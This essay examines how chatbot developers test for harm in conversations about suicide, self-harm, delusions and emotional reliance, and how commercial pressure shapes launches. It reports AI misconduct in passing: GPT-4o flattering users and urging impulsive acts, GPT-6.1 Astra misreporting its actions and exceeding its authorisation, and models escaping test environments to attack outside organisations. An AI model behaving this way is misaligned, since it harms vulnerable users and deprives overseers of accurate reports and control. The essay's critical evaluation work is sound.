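Reading the whole transcript wouldn't solve the problem either. A calm person and an agitated person can write the same words, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Even trained staff struggle to judge risk at a single meeting. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their final contact.

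To detect this kind of harm, researchers would have to measure the user as well as the chatbot. Morrin suggests asking users after a chat how certain they are of a belief, whether they would still consider evidence against it, how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would then track the users' sleep and behaviour. They would also need a comparison group, because someone becoming manic may sleep less and write more whatever the chatbot does.

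Studies like this are possible. Peart and colleagues describe a three-week experiment with 1,364 US adults in which people given a deliberately sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also describe a four-week randomised study of 981 people, in which those who used a chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and less socialising. But if people choose how much to use it, loneliness could be causing them to use it more. Researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random to find out.

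The size of such a trial depends on what it measures. If people's sleep has a standard deviation of one hour, researchers would need about 565 people on each version of the chatbot for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-minute difference in average sleep. A large company could manage that before a launch. Detecting a doubling of a rare crisis from 0.1% to 0.2% of users would take about 23,500 people on each version and would expose some of them to serious harm. For outcomes that rare, Morrin proposes monitoring after release, with clinicians reporting suspected cases and patients agreeing to share their chats and health records.

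The article proposes a research agenda without testing it. It makes a good case that reply-based tests can miss harm, but it can't show how often they do or how much of the deterioration chatbots cause.

### When the experts disagree

Morrin also wants researchers to track how risk changes from one reply to the next. Rein and colleagues tried something similar, asking clinicians to label the safety of each reply, but withdrew the analysis because the labels were too inconsistent.

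Rein and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of the time raters agree and *c* is the share expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The clinicians' kappa was about 0.03 when they rated individual replies and 0.64 when they applied the written criteria to the final replies in the same conversations. Rein and colleagues could still report that models met 68.5% of the weighted criteria in longer conversations, compared with 74.2% in single exchanges, but they couldn't say whether the models had deteriorated or the longer conversations were just harder.

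OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. That would be a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.42 to 0.54 if they rejected half the replies, but only about 0.09 to 0.28 if they rejected a fifth.

More training may not make raters agree. Peart and colleagues describe a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly because they had different priorities, such as safety or keeping the patient engaged. Chacón Sartori asked two psychologists which conversation they preferred in each of 17 pairs, and they agreed on 8, about what chance would give. His employer, MindSurf, had built one of the two systems being compared.

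Experts agree more on narrow questions, such as whether a reply named a crisis service, than on broad ones, such as whether it was safe. The Oxford team's two support workers, choosing from five clearly defined response levels, agreed in 15 of 18 cases. Tests of specific behaviour are therefore more reliable than tests that ask when a conversation became harmful. Cheng and colleagues and Liao and colleagues both used a language model to judge every reply. Labels produced this way may be more consistent than clinicians' labels, but they can still be wrong.

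### How realistic are simulated users?

Mock and colleagues checked the realism of their simulated teenagers more carefully than most. Four clinicians rated short samples of simulated conversation without knowing which model had written them. They rated the chosen model's samples "very realistic" in 7 of 12 ratings and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. But no teenagers checked the messages. Clinicians mostly know young people who have reached a clinic, and those who confide only in a chatbot may write differently.

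Other researchers did less to check whether their simulations were realistic. Chacón Sartori acknowledges that his simulated users could be difficult to handle and still sound nothing like real people seeking help. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write the patients' life stories, play the patients and judge the replies, so the whole test depended on how one model represents distressed people.

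It isn't clear whether this makes the tests too hard or too easy. People may be more open with a machine than these tests assume. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment in which people interviewed by a virtual human felt less afraid to disclose things when they believed it was fully automated. But they also cite a study of 35 appointments with British family doctors in which only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss.

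Unrealistic users are less of a problem when researchers compare two models, since both face the same user. The finding that GPT-5.5 did much worse when warning signs were spread out also doesn't depend on the script matching a typical chat. But researchers need real conversations to estimate how often people receive bad replies, because that estimate is only accurate if the chats are typical.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

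The best evidence that test sets exaggerate everyday danger comes from Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared Ash's results on published tests with 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot.

On the test prompts about suicide and self-harm, Ash's failure rate ranged from 0.4% to 11.27%, depending on the test. The rates for general-purpose models were 29.0% to 54.4%. In the real conversations, the researchers found no case of suicide risk in which Ash failed to provide crisis resources. They found that it missed three mentions of self-harm without suicidal intent, or 0.015% of all conversations.

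To find these cases, they had a language model read each conversation four times and flag possible suicide or self-harm risk. Ash also has a separate classifier that shows users a banner with crisis resources. Clinical psychologists reviewed conversations that the language model had flagged and the classifier had missed. In the first 10,000 conversations, one flag in four readings was enough for a review. In the rest, it took three. A conversation counted as a failure if the psychologists confirmed the risk and Ash hadn't offered crisis resources itself.

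The three failures were 0.38% of the conversations the language model flagged, which implies about 790 flagged conversations. With so few failures, the true rate could be as high as about 1.1%, which would still be a good result for a system handling people at risk.

The comparison with the test sets is much less fair than it looks. The researchers tested the Ash model without its classifier, while real users had the model and classifier together. The highest failure rates also come from a test that counted any direct answer to 30 questions about suicide as a failure, even when the question was factual and harmless. GPT-5 answered all the lowest-risk questions directly and none of the most dangerous ones, which is mostly the desired behavior, yet its overall failure rate was 54.4%. Ash answered only about 5% of the lowest-risk questions directly, so part of its better score comes from answering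 fewer harmless questions directly.

The audit also passed any conversation in which a banner appeared, even if Ash's next reply was cold or encouraged the user's hopelessness. The psychologists never saw conversations that both the language model and the classifier had missed, which could include the sort of indirect disclosure that models in the other studies handled badly, so Stamatis and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. If there were 50 such conversations among the 20,000, the failure rate among people at risk would be about 6% instead of 0.38%.

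The general lesson probably applies to ChatGPT and Claude, since OpenAI's estimates from its own traffic also show far fewer failures than its difficult tests. A low overall rate can still hide frequent failures among the few users in danger. Ash's failure rate, however, doesn't apply to either chatbot. People open Ash to talk about their mental health, which makes distress easier to recognise than when someone mentions it while asking for a recipe. Slingshot also trained Ash on therapy data and added a classifier for this particular danger. The audit didn't measure delusions or dependence, where a crisis banner may not help much.

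## Does a bad test result stop a launch?

A bad test result can stop a launch. In the clearest example, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it misreported its own actions in tests and did things it had no permission to do. That case didn't involve emotional conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released models that did worse than earlier ones in tests about self-harm, and OpenAI has also released models that did worse in tests about emotional reliance and mental health.

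The public evidence is lopsided because developers usually publish system cards only for models they release. If a bad score leads a company to spend two more weeks retraining a model, outsiders will probably never hear about it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI wanted this update to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal to post-training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people can also favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

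Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest reply scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The honest reply scores higher until *w* reaches one third. If *w* starts at 0, two changes that each add 0.2 would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would raise it to 0.4, and training would start to favour flattery. In its early assessment, OpenAI similarly said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that the combination may have shifted the model towards flattery.

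Before OpenAI launched the new version of GPT-4o, its offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no release test measured it.

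OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It launched the update, mainly because of positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The test results were little help in judging sycophancy, though at the time they may have seemed more solid than a vague feeling. The offline evaluations didn't measure it, and the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to get. A model that had learned to flatter people would probably do well on those ratings, so the good result couldn't show whether the chatbot was better or just more flattering.

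OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI didn't announce the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medication, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and started the rollback on Monday.

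In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account three days later, it promised to formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It also committed to blocking launches on the basis of imperfect measurements or testers' judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

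### GPT-5 launched before the tests existed

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about three months after that promise. OpenAI said in its system card that it was still working on better tests for mental and emotional distress. It had no release test for emotional reliance, or for conversations with users showing signs of psychosis, mania or delusions, so no score on these subjects could have stopped the launch.

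OpenAI later ran its new tests on the August 15 version. That version scored 0.507 on emotional reliance and 0.273 on mental health, compared with 0.976 and 0.926 for the October 3 version. These were the August version's two lowest scores across the 13 categories in OpenAI's table. Its next lowest was 0.653, for threatening harassment. Its two self-harm scores were 0.874 and 0.805.

The model did worst on the two subjects that OpenAI had not been testing, partly because OpenAI chose difficult cases for the new tests. But OpenAI raised both scores above 0.9 within seven weeks. If it had built the tests a few months earlier, it could have made many of the same corrections before releasing GPT-5.

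A score of 0.273 might not have stopped the launch of GPT-5. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Thinking knowing it had scored only 0.684 on mental health, which means it failed nearly a third of the cases. That was still a clear improvement on the previous model, GPT-5 Thinking, which had scored 0.466. OpenAI seems to care more about whether a new model beats the old one than whether it reaches a fixed score. If GPT-4o would have done even worse than GPT-5 on these tests, OpenAI might have launched GPT-5 anyway.

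### Releases that followed a measured decline

By November 2025, OpenAI had made both subjects part of its review before release, so it could see when a new model was worse on them. The table shows four declines that OpenAI published at launch, from the October version of GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 Instant and from GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant.

| New model | Test | Old score | New score | Share of bad replies |
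|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Emotional reliance, fixed conversations | 0.986 | 0.945 | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Mental health, fixed conversations | 0.944 | 0.883 | 5.6% to 11.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Self-harm, fixed conversations | 0.923 | 0.895 | 7.7% to 10.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Self-harm, simulated users | 0.920 | 0.911 | 8.0% to 8.9% |

OpenAI called both of GPT-5.1 Instant's declines slight, but the share of bad replies roughly doubled on the mental health test and quadrupled on the emotional reliance test. If each test still contained about 1,000 conversations, as in October, both declines were about five times the standard error and very unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI pointed out that the new model still did better than the August version of GPT-5, and that the tests use worst-case conversations.

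OpenAI also reported early results from its A/B tests with real users. GPT-5.1 Instant looked slightly better than the old version on mental health. It looked worse on emotional reliance, as it had in the offline test. OpenAI had low confidence in both results. It released the model, said it was investigating and promised to improve the model's behaviour where needed.

Readers could not easily judge how serious the declines were. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that OpenAI's document gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contained beyond the category names.

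OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model got better at avoiding emotional reliance in conversations with simulated users (0.952 to 0.992) and at handling requests about nonviolent crime, but got worse on self-harm and sexual content. On health questions, it was also worse at deciding when to ask for more information before referring someone for emergency care. OpenAI had designed the model to give fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends. This may also have made it less cautious with dangerous conversations, although OpenAI did not suggest this explanation.

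The size of the self-harm decline is unclear because OpenAI's later measurements differed. In March, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.9 points below GPT-5.2 Instant with simulated users. When OpenAI scored both models again in May, GPT-5.2 Instant got 0.976 and GPT-5.3 Instant got 0.924, a difference of 5.2 points, and the newer model's share of bad replies was about three times as high. By August, GPT-5.3 Instant's score had fallen to 0.816. OpenAI warns that tests and models change, but anyone who read only the launch document would have thought the decline was negligible.

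OpenAI can repair a model after release. In OpenAI's August results, the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant did much better on this test than the May original. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced it in ChatGPT, lost about half of that improvement, and OpenAI released Sol despite the statistically significant decline.

Another decline came in October, when OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, used on ChatGPT's free and Go plans, to give shorter and less flattering replies. Infobae reports that the updated model made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on MentalHealthBench also fell from 51.73 to 48.68. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that the company developed this test with more than 80 licensed experts to cover a wide range of mental health conversations, including everyday stress.

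The new MentalHealthBench score has a standard error of about 0.97 points. If the old score was equally precise, the decline was about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, so it was probably real. Replies were about 12% shorter on OpenAI's general health test, and shorter replies may account for some of the decline. OpenAI was trying to make the model less flattering, a fault it had failed to test for in April 2025, and that is a good reason to accept some losses elsewhere. But it published no comparison showing how much less flattering the new version was, so outsiders can't tell whether the trade was worthwhile.

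### What an A/B test can show

When it released GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI said it had reviewed safety in online experiments with real users and "did not observe an increase" in bad replies about self-harm. It made the same argument for GPT-5.5 Instant in May and GPT-5.6 Sol in August. Each time, it promised to investigate why the online results differed from the offline test results. The mental health sections of the May and August system cards don't include findings from the earlier investigations.

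The argument has some merit, because a model could get worse at handling difficult simulated users without getting noticeably worse for real people. But an A/B test can show this only if it includes enough people in danger.

Suppose OpenAI gives a new version to 100,000 users and compares them with 100,000 users of the old one. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 150 people in each group over a week. Suppose also that the old version gives a bad reply to 10% of these people and the new version to 13%. That would be 15 people with the old version and about 20 with the new one.

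The standard error of the difference is √(150 × 0.10 × 0.90 + 150 × 0.13 × 0.87), or about 5.5 people. The expected difference is only 4.5 people, so chance could easily produce a difference that size or hide a real one. An experiment of this size would detect the increase only about one time in eight.

If exactly 15 people in each group received a bad reply, OpenAI could truthfully report that it had seen no increase. But the 95% margin of error would be about seven percentage points, so the true rate could still have risen from 10% to almost 17%. The experiment would detect larger increases more reliably. If the rate doubled to 20%, it would detect the change about 70% of the time.

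A result that weak should barely change anyone's mind. Suppose that after the offline tests, someone saw a 60% chance of a real increase from 10% to 13%. If an A/B test of this size then found no significant increase, they should still put the chance at about 57%.

To detect the increase 80% of the time, OpenAI would need about 1.2 million users in each group, including about 1,770 people at risk. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so this would be feasible. But about 53 more people at risk would get a bad reply during the experiment than if everyone had kept the old version. If OpenAI skipped the larger experiment and launched the new version to a billion people, about 45,000 more people would get a bad reply every week.

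The real numbers could be better or worse than these. OpenAI has not published the size of its experiments or how many bad replies it found. But it was highly confident that GPT-5.1 Thinking improved on emotional reliance with real users, so its online measurements can sometimes produce clear results. Those measurements can also miss people who only hint at suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI's argument also fits poorly with its promise in 2025, after the GPT-4o update, to be willing to block a launch even if the A/B results looked good. It never promised to block every model with a decline, but when GPT-5.6 Sol had a significant decline on self-harm, OpenAI reassured readers with an online result whose precision it had not published.

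### Claude Fable 5 and the system prompt

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners. In its summary of the safety tests, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

The single-turn tests gave no sign of a problem, with both forms scoring above 99%. The multi-turn results were much worse.

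| Model | Appropriate throughout, no system prompt | Appropriate throughout, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% (±13) | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 54% (±14) | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |

Anthropic counts a conversation as a success only if the model behaved appropriately from start to finish. This is stricter than OpenAI's reply-by-reply measure, so the two companies' numbers aren't comparable.

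If the margins of error are at the usual 95% level, the test used only about 50 conversations for each of the new models. Mythos 5's 16-point drop from Mythos Preview could be due to chance, since the combined margin of error is about 19 points.

Anthropic's policy experts read the transcripts and also thought Mythos 5 was slightly weaker overall. It more often suggested substitute behaviours for self-harm, whose use clinicians dispute and which have not been shown to reduce the urge. It was also more likely to give users a diagnosis they hadn't mentioned, such as depression. But it was better at acknowledging hopelessness without agreeing that nothing would change.

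Anthropic responded by changing the Claude.ai system prompt before release. With the new prompt, Fable 5 scored 96%, compared with 85% for Opus 4.8. People using Claude.ai may have received better replies after the launch, even though the underlying model had not improved. The 96% could be somewhat too high if Anthropic wrote the new instructions after seeing the model fail the same test.

The instructions reduced the substitute suggestions and the diagnoses, but were less effective at stopping the model from describing self-harm as a useful way to cope. Anthropic left that problem for future training, and Fable 5.1 still had it three months later.

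Other companies' apps, such as tutoring or companion apps, don't get the Claude.ai prompt. Their own instructions could make the model safer or less safe, so Fable 5's 58% isn't their success rate either. Nobody knows that rate unless the app's developer runs its own multi-turn test.

For example, with the Claude.ai prompt, the model refers people with eating disorders to a working helpline, but Anthropic warned that without the prompt it may still mention one that has closed. Someone using another app built on the same model could therefore get a dead number.

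Anthropic encouraged developers to add comparable safeguards to apps whose users may be in distress. This is sensible advice, but it works only if developers find it in a very long system card and follow it. Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 off the API until it had trained the problem out of the model. That would have protected people using those apps, but delayed the model for the many developers whose products have nothing to do with mental health.

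Anthropic handled biological weapons very differently in the same release. It had set written thresholds for dangerous capabilities and concluded that the model was close enough to the higher threshold to need new restrictions. It added classifiers that block certain biology requests in Fable 5, and it gave only vetted partners access to the version without those classifiers. Anthropic published no such threshold for conversations about suicide.

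### No published pass mark

OpenAI hasn't published a minimum score for these conversations either. In May 2026 it referred to "our safety bar" but gave no number. It released GPT-5.1 Thinking in November 2025 with a mental health score of 0.684, so any fixed minimum it had for mental health at the time was no higher than that.

OpenAI compares each new model with the one it will replace. For GPT-5.5 Instant, it used an exact McNemar test, which counts only the prompts where one model passed and the other failed. Suppose both models answer 200 prompts. Only the new model fails on ten of them, and only the old one fails on four. The new model has six more failures, but the *p*-value is about 0.18, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so OpenAI would call the models comparable.

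This is a reasonable way to avoid overreacting to chance, but "comparable" only means that the test did not find a statistically significant difference. Small tests rarely find one, so if a developer launches whenever there is no significant decline, using fewer test prompts makes it easier to launch.

Small declines can also add up over several releases. In OpenAI's May results, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.936 on the fixed self-harm test, GPT-5.3 Instant 0.884 and GPT-5.5 Instant 0.878. OpenAI reasonably called GPT-5.5 Instant comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant. But a comparison with only the previous model doesn't show that GPT-5.5 Instant's failure rate was almost twice that of GPT-5.2 Instant (12.2% and 6.4%).

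Blocking a launch whenever any safety score falls would be impractical. OpenAI reported 11 safety scores for GPT-5.3 Instant on these two kinds of test. If a new model were as safe as the old one and each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, there would be a one in 2,048 chance that none would fall. Even if OpenAI blocked a launch only after a statistically significant decline, testing each score at the usual significance level would wrongly block about a quarter of equally safe models.

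A better rule would be to decide before testing how much worse a new model may do on each subject, then require evidence that it stays within that limit. Suppose the old model fails 10% of conversations about self-harm and the developer will accept at most 12%. The developer would need about 2,800 separate conversations per model for an equally safe replacement to have an 80% chance of passing. That would be a large test, but a developer can run thousands of conversations with simulated users without putting anyone in danger. The conversations would still have to be varied, and the grader would have to be accurate enough to detect a two-point difference.

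A statistically significant bad result hasn't, on its own, decided whether a model launches. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than its predecessor on gore and sexual content, by a statistically significant margin, and OpenAI released it with extra safeguards outside the model for sexual content and for users it believed were under 18. OpenAI responded to a bad result by changing the product around the model, as Anthropic did with its system prompt. This can work well, but the company should then publish a test of the complete product.

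### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that could carry out complicated tasks with little human help, over safety concerns. It had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its assigned task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done.

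According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than before to give up on hard tasks. OpenAI decided that this improvement did not make up for the failures. It seems to have kept the part of its May 2025 promise about deception.

It is less clear why declines on self-harm did not have the same effect. One reason may be that a chatbot's bad reply affects the person reading it, while a model that uses outside tools without permission can damage the systems of people who never chose to use it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes several recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' websites and services, including Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny for the same type of behaviour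 that GPT-6.1 Astra showed in testing.

Deception may also be harder to contain with a safeguard outside the model. A classifier can trigger a crisis helpline message when someone mentions suicide, but if a model misreports its actions, the user may have no reason to suspect anything is wrong. And the deception failures may have been larger than the declines on self-harm.

Jain said OpenAI would still use the base model for later versions of GPT-6, and would look for the cause of the problems and reward the correct behaviour in further training. The October card for two smaller models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has separate sections on obeying restrictions and deceiving users, alongside the mental health tests with simulated users. But news reports on GPT-6.1 Astra give neither its scores nor the minimum it had to reach, so outsiders can't tell how badly a model has to fail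 before OpenAI decides not to release it.

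## How much of the gap comes from commercial pressure?

Commercial pressure can weaken release testing. A company may set a launch date before it finishes testing, hurry to keep up with a rival, or choose the version of a chatbot that people like best and use most. Any delay also hurts the company straight away, while the harm from a bad launch is rare, often comes months later and falls mainly on users.

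There is some evidence for all of this at OpenAI. But most reports of hurried testing concern catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so they are only indirect evidence about emotional conversations. Some gaps also have causes that would exist even if nobody made money from chatbots.

### The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024

GPT-4o was the first big model to go through OpenAI's new testing protocol for catastrophic risks, which the company defined as events that could kill or severely harm many people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed this work into one week. Three people familiar with the matter told the paper that some safety staff had felt pressured to rush so that OpenAI could meet the launch date its leaders had set, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI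 had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI would allow more time in future. A member of the testing team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and "just not the best way to do it".

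He also said that he and senior leaders had agreed in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team rehearsed in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The fallback plan makes the party look less reckless, because OpenAI expected to have something it could safely launch even if the tests went badly. But it also suggests that the date was fixed, and that a bad result would have changed which model came out but probably not when. The plan also gives no protection against a fault that nobody is testing for, since the older version may well have it too.

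OpenAI did delay the new voice feature until the autumn for further safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. The same feature raised concerns about attachment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that outside testers with early access to it told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when testing ended. OpenAI named emotional reliance as a risk that August.

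The rushed tests didn't cover emotional conversations, so spending more time on them would not have shown OpenAI whether GPT-4o made lonely people dependent. Time pressure could have mattered indirectly, because staff struggling to finish the existing tests have little time to design new ones, but the Post's sources didn't claim this happened.

### What lawsuits add to the story

Several lawsuits make more damaging allegations. Michael Lines, a Californian who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025, is suing OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o. His complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, alleges that OpenAI had planned to release the model later in 2024, but that Sam Altman, its chief executive, moved the launch up to May 13 because Google was going to present a new Gemini model on May 14. It also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who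 asked for more time. Florida made the same claims in June 2026, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Sakshi Post's *Families sue OpenAI over alleged suicides, psychological harm linked to ChatGPT* reports that families who sued in November 2025 also claimed OpenAI had rushed its testing to beat Gemini.

The claim that Altman overruled his safety staff is still only an allegation. Repeating it in more lawsuits doesn't make it more likely to be true, because the lawyers may all be relying on the same few news reports. The Post reported that testers compressed the work despite complaints from employees, but it did not report that Altman overruled anyone. The testing team's representative said top executives had fully supported the team.

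Lines's complaint also confuses two launches. It quotes a tester who called the shorter testing time "reckless" as if the remark were about GPT-4o, but the quote comes from an April 2025 Financial Times article about newer models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* attributes the remark to someone who was a tester when that article was published, nearly a year after GPT-4o came out.

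Testimony under oath is better evidence. At the trial of Elon Musk's case against Altman in spring 2026, the court saw a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model didn't need to go through the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Lines's complaint cites testimony by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, that Altman launched another model, GPT-4 Turbo, without the safety board's review.

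This testimony matters for emotional conversations too, although none of it is about them. If a company can launch a model without a safety review, the people who could stop the launch may never see a bad test score, whatever the subject.

Florida's complaint also quotes an email to the directors from Jan Leike, who led a team working on the control of very advanced AI. He wrote that OpenAI was "prioritizing the product and revenue above all else", with safety coming third. Leike resigned days after the launch of GPT-4o. He knew the company's priorities firsthand, but he was also arguing for more resources for his own field, which wasn't mental health.

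### Less time for each test

The Financial Times article described a general decline in testing time. It drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers only days for o3, a model that reasons before it answers. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, sources said the company wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

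OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

This is a reasonable answer for single-turn tests. A program can collect and grade thousands of replies overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 could cover more replies than several months in 2023. But automation is less help when testers don't yet know what to look for. According to the same Financial Times article, as cited in Lines's complaint, a person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing. A company also can't use automation to find out in a week how a month of daily conversations affects someone's friendships.

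More recent evidence comes from emails described in Ekonomist's *Çalışanlar uyardı ama OpenAI hız dedi*, a Turkish article from September 2026 that summarises New York Times reporting. In the emails, two OpenAI employees warned senior managers that the company wasn't supervising its newest models closely enough during tests. The managers answered that testing had to go as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. Employees said no extra safeguards followed. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several other organisations.

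These emails are the clearest evidence that launch dates affected testing, because managers gave that reason themselves at the time. The emails are about supervising models that can act on computer systems, though. It is a fair guess that staff testing emotional conversations worked to the same dates, but no published email shows this.

Staff may not always know what they are supposed to test. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, quotes a former OpenAI employee who found safety procedures "very siloed" and could never really tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises. In an organisation like that, people can easily overlook a promise to test for a new harm, especially before a deadline.

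### The pace of releases

The table lists the months in which OpenAI launched new chat models, starting with GPT-5. It leaves out updates to existing models and models made only for coding.

| Month | New chat models | Months since the previous launch month |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | – |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 3 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 1 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 3 |
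| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 1 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | 1 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 |

The average interval is a little under two months. OpenAI also updated existing models in October 2025 and in June, August and October 2026. Counting those updates, it released a new or changed chat model about every five and a half weeks, and in every month from March to October 2026. In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI made five major updates to it, or about one every ten weeks.

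Models released a few weeks apart may each get more than a few weeks of testing, because teams can work on several at once. Teams can also reuse their tests, and a small update needs less checking than a new model. Frequent releases can help users too, because OpenAI can correct a fault sooner, as it did with GPT-5.5 Instant in June.

But some research takes too long to fit this schedule. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran the four-week study of loneliness mentioned earlier. OpenAI published the results in March 2025. If it ran such a study on every new model, it would typically replace the model before the results were in. It could still study the model already in use and apply the lessons to the next one.

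Companies lose more by delaying a release when they have rivals. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the median lead in overall capability lasted about seven weeks. A company with a lead of that length would lose more than a quarter of it by testing for two more weeks if its rival didn't also wait.

That figure is about overall capability, and someone who uses ChatGPT to talk about a divorce may not care which company has the best model for mathematics. Companies compete for such users more on how a chatbot feels to talk to.

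### When people come back for the wrong reasons

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. They report that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some OpenAI researchers had never thought these numbers mattered. By April 2025, the return rate had become an important yardstick. OpenAI released an update that month that flattered users, and four employees said people were more likely to come back daily to the version it had chosen.

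OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is true for most people, but someone who cancels dinner with friends to keep chatting also counts as a returning user, so the measure can rise as emotional reliance gets worse.

By October 2025, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and more likely to challenge delusional ideas. Some users complained that it was cold. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told all staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

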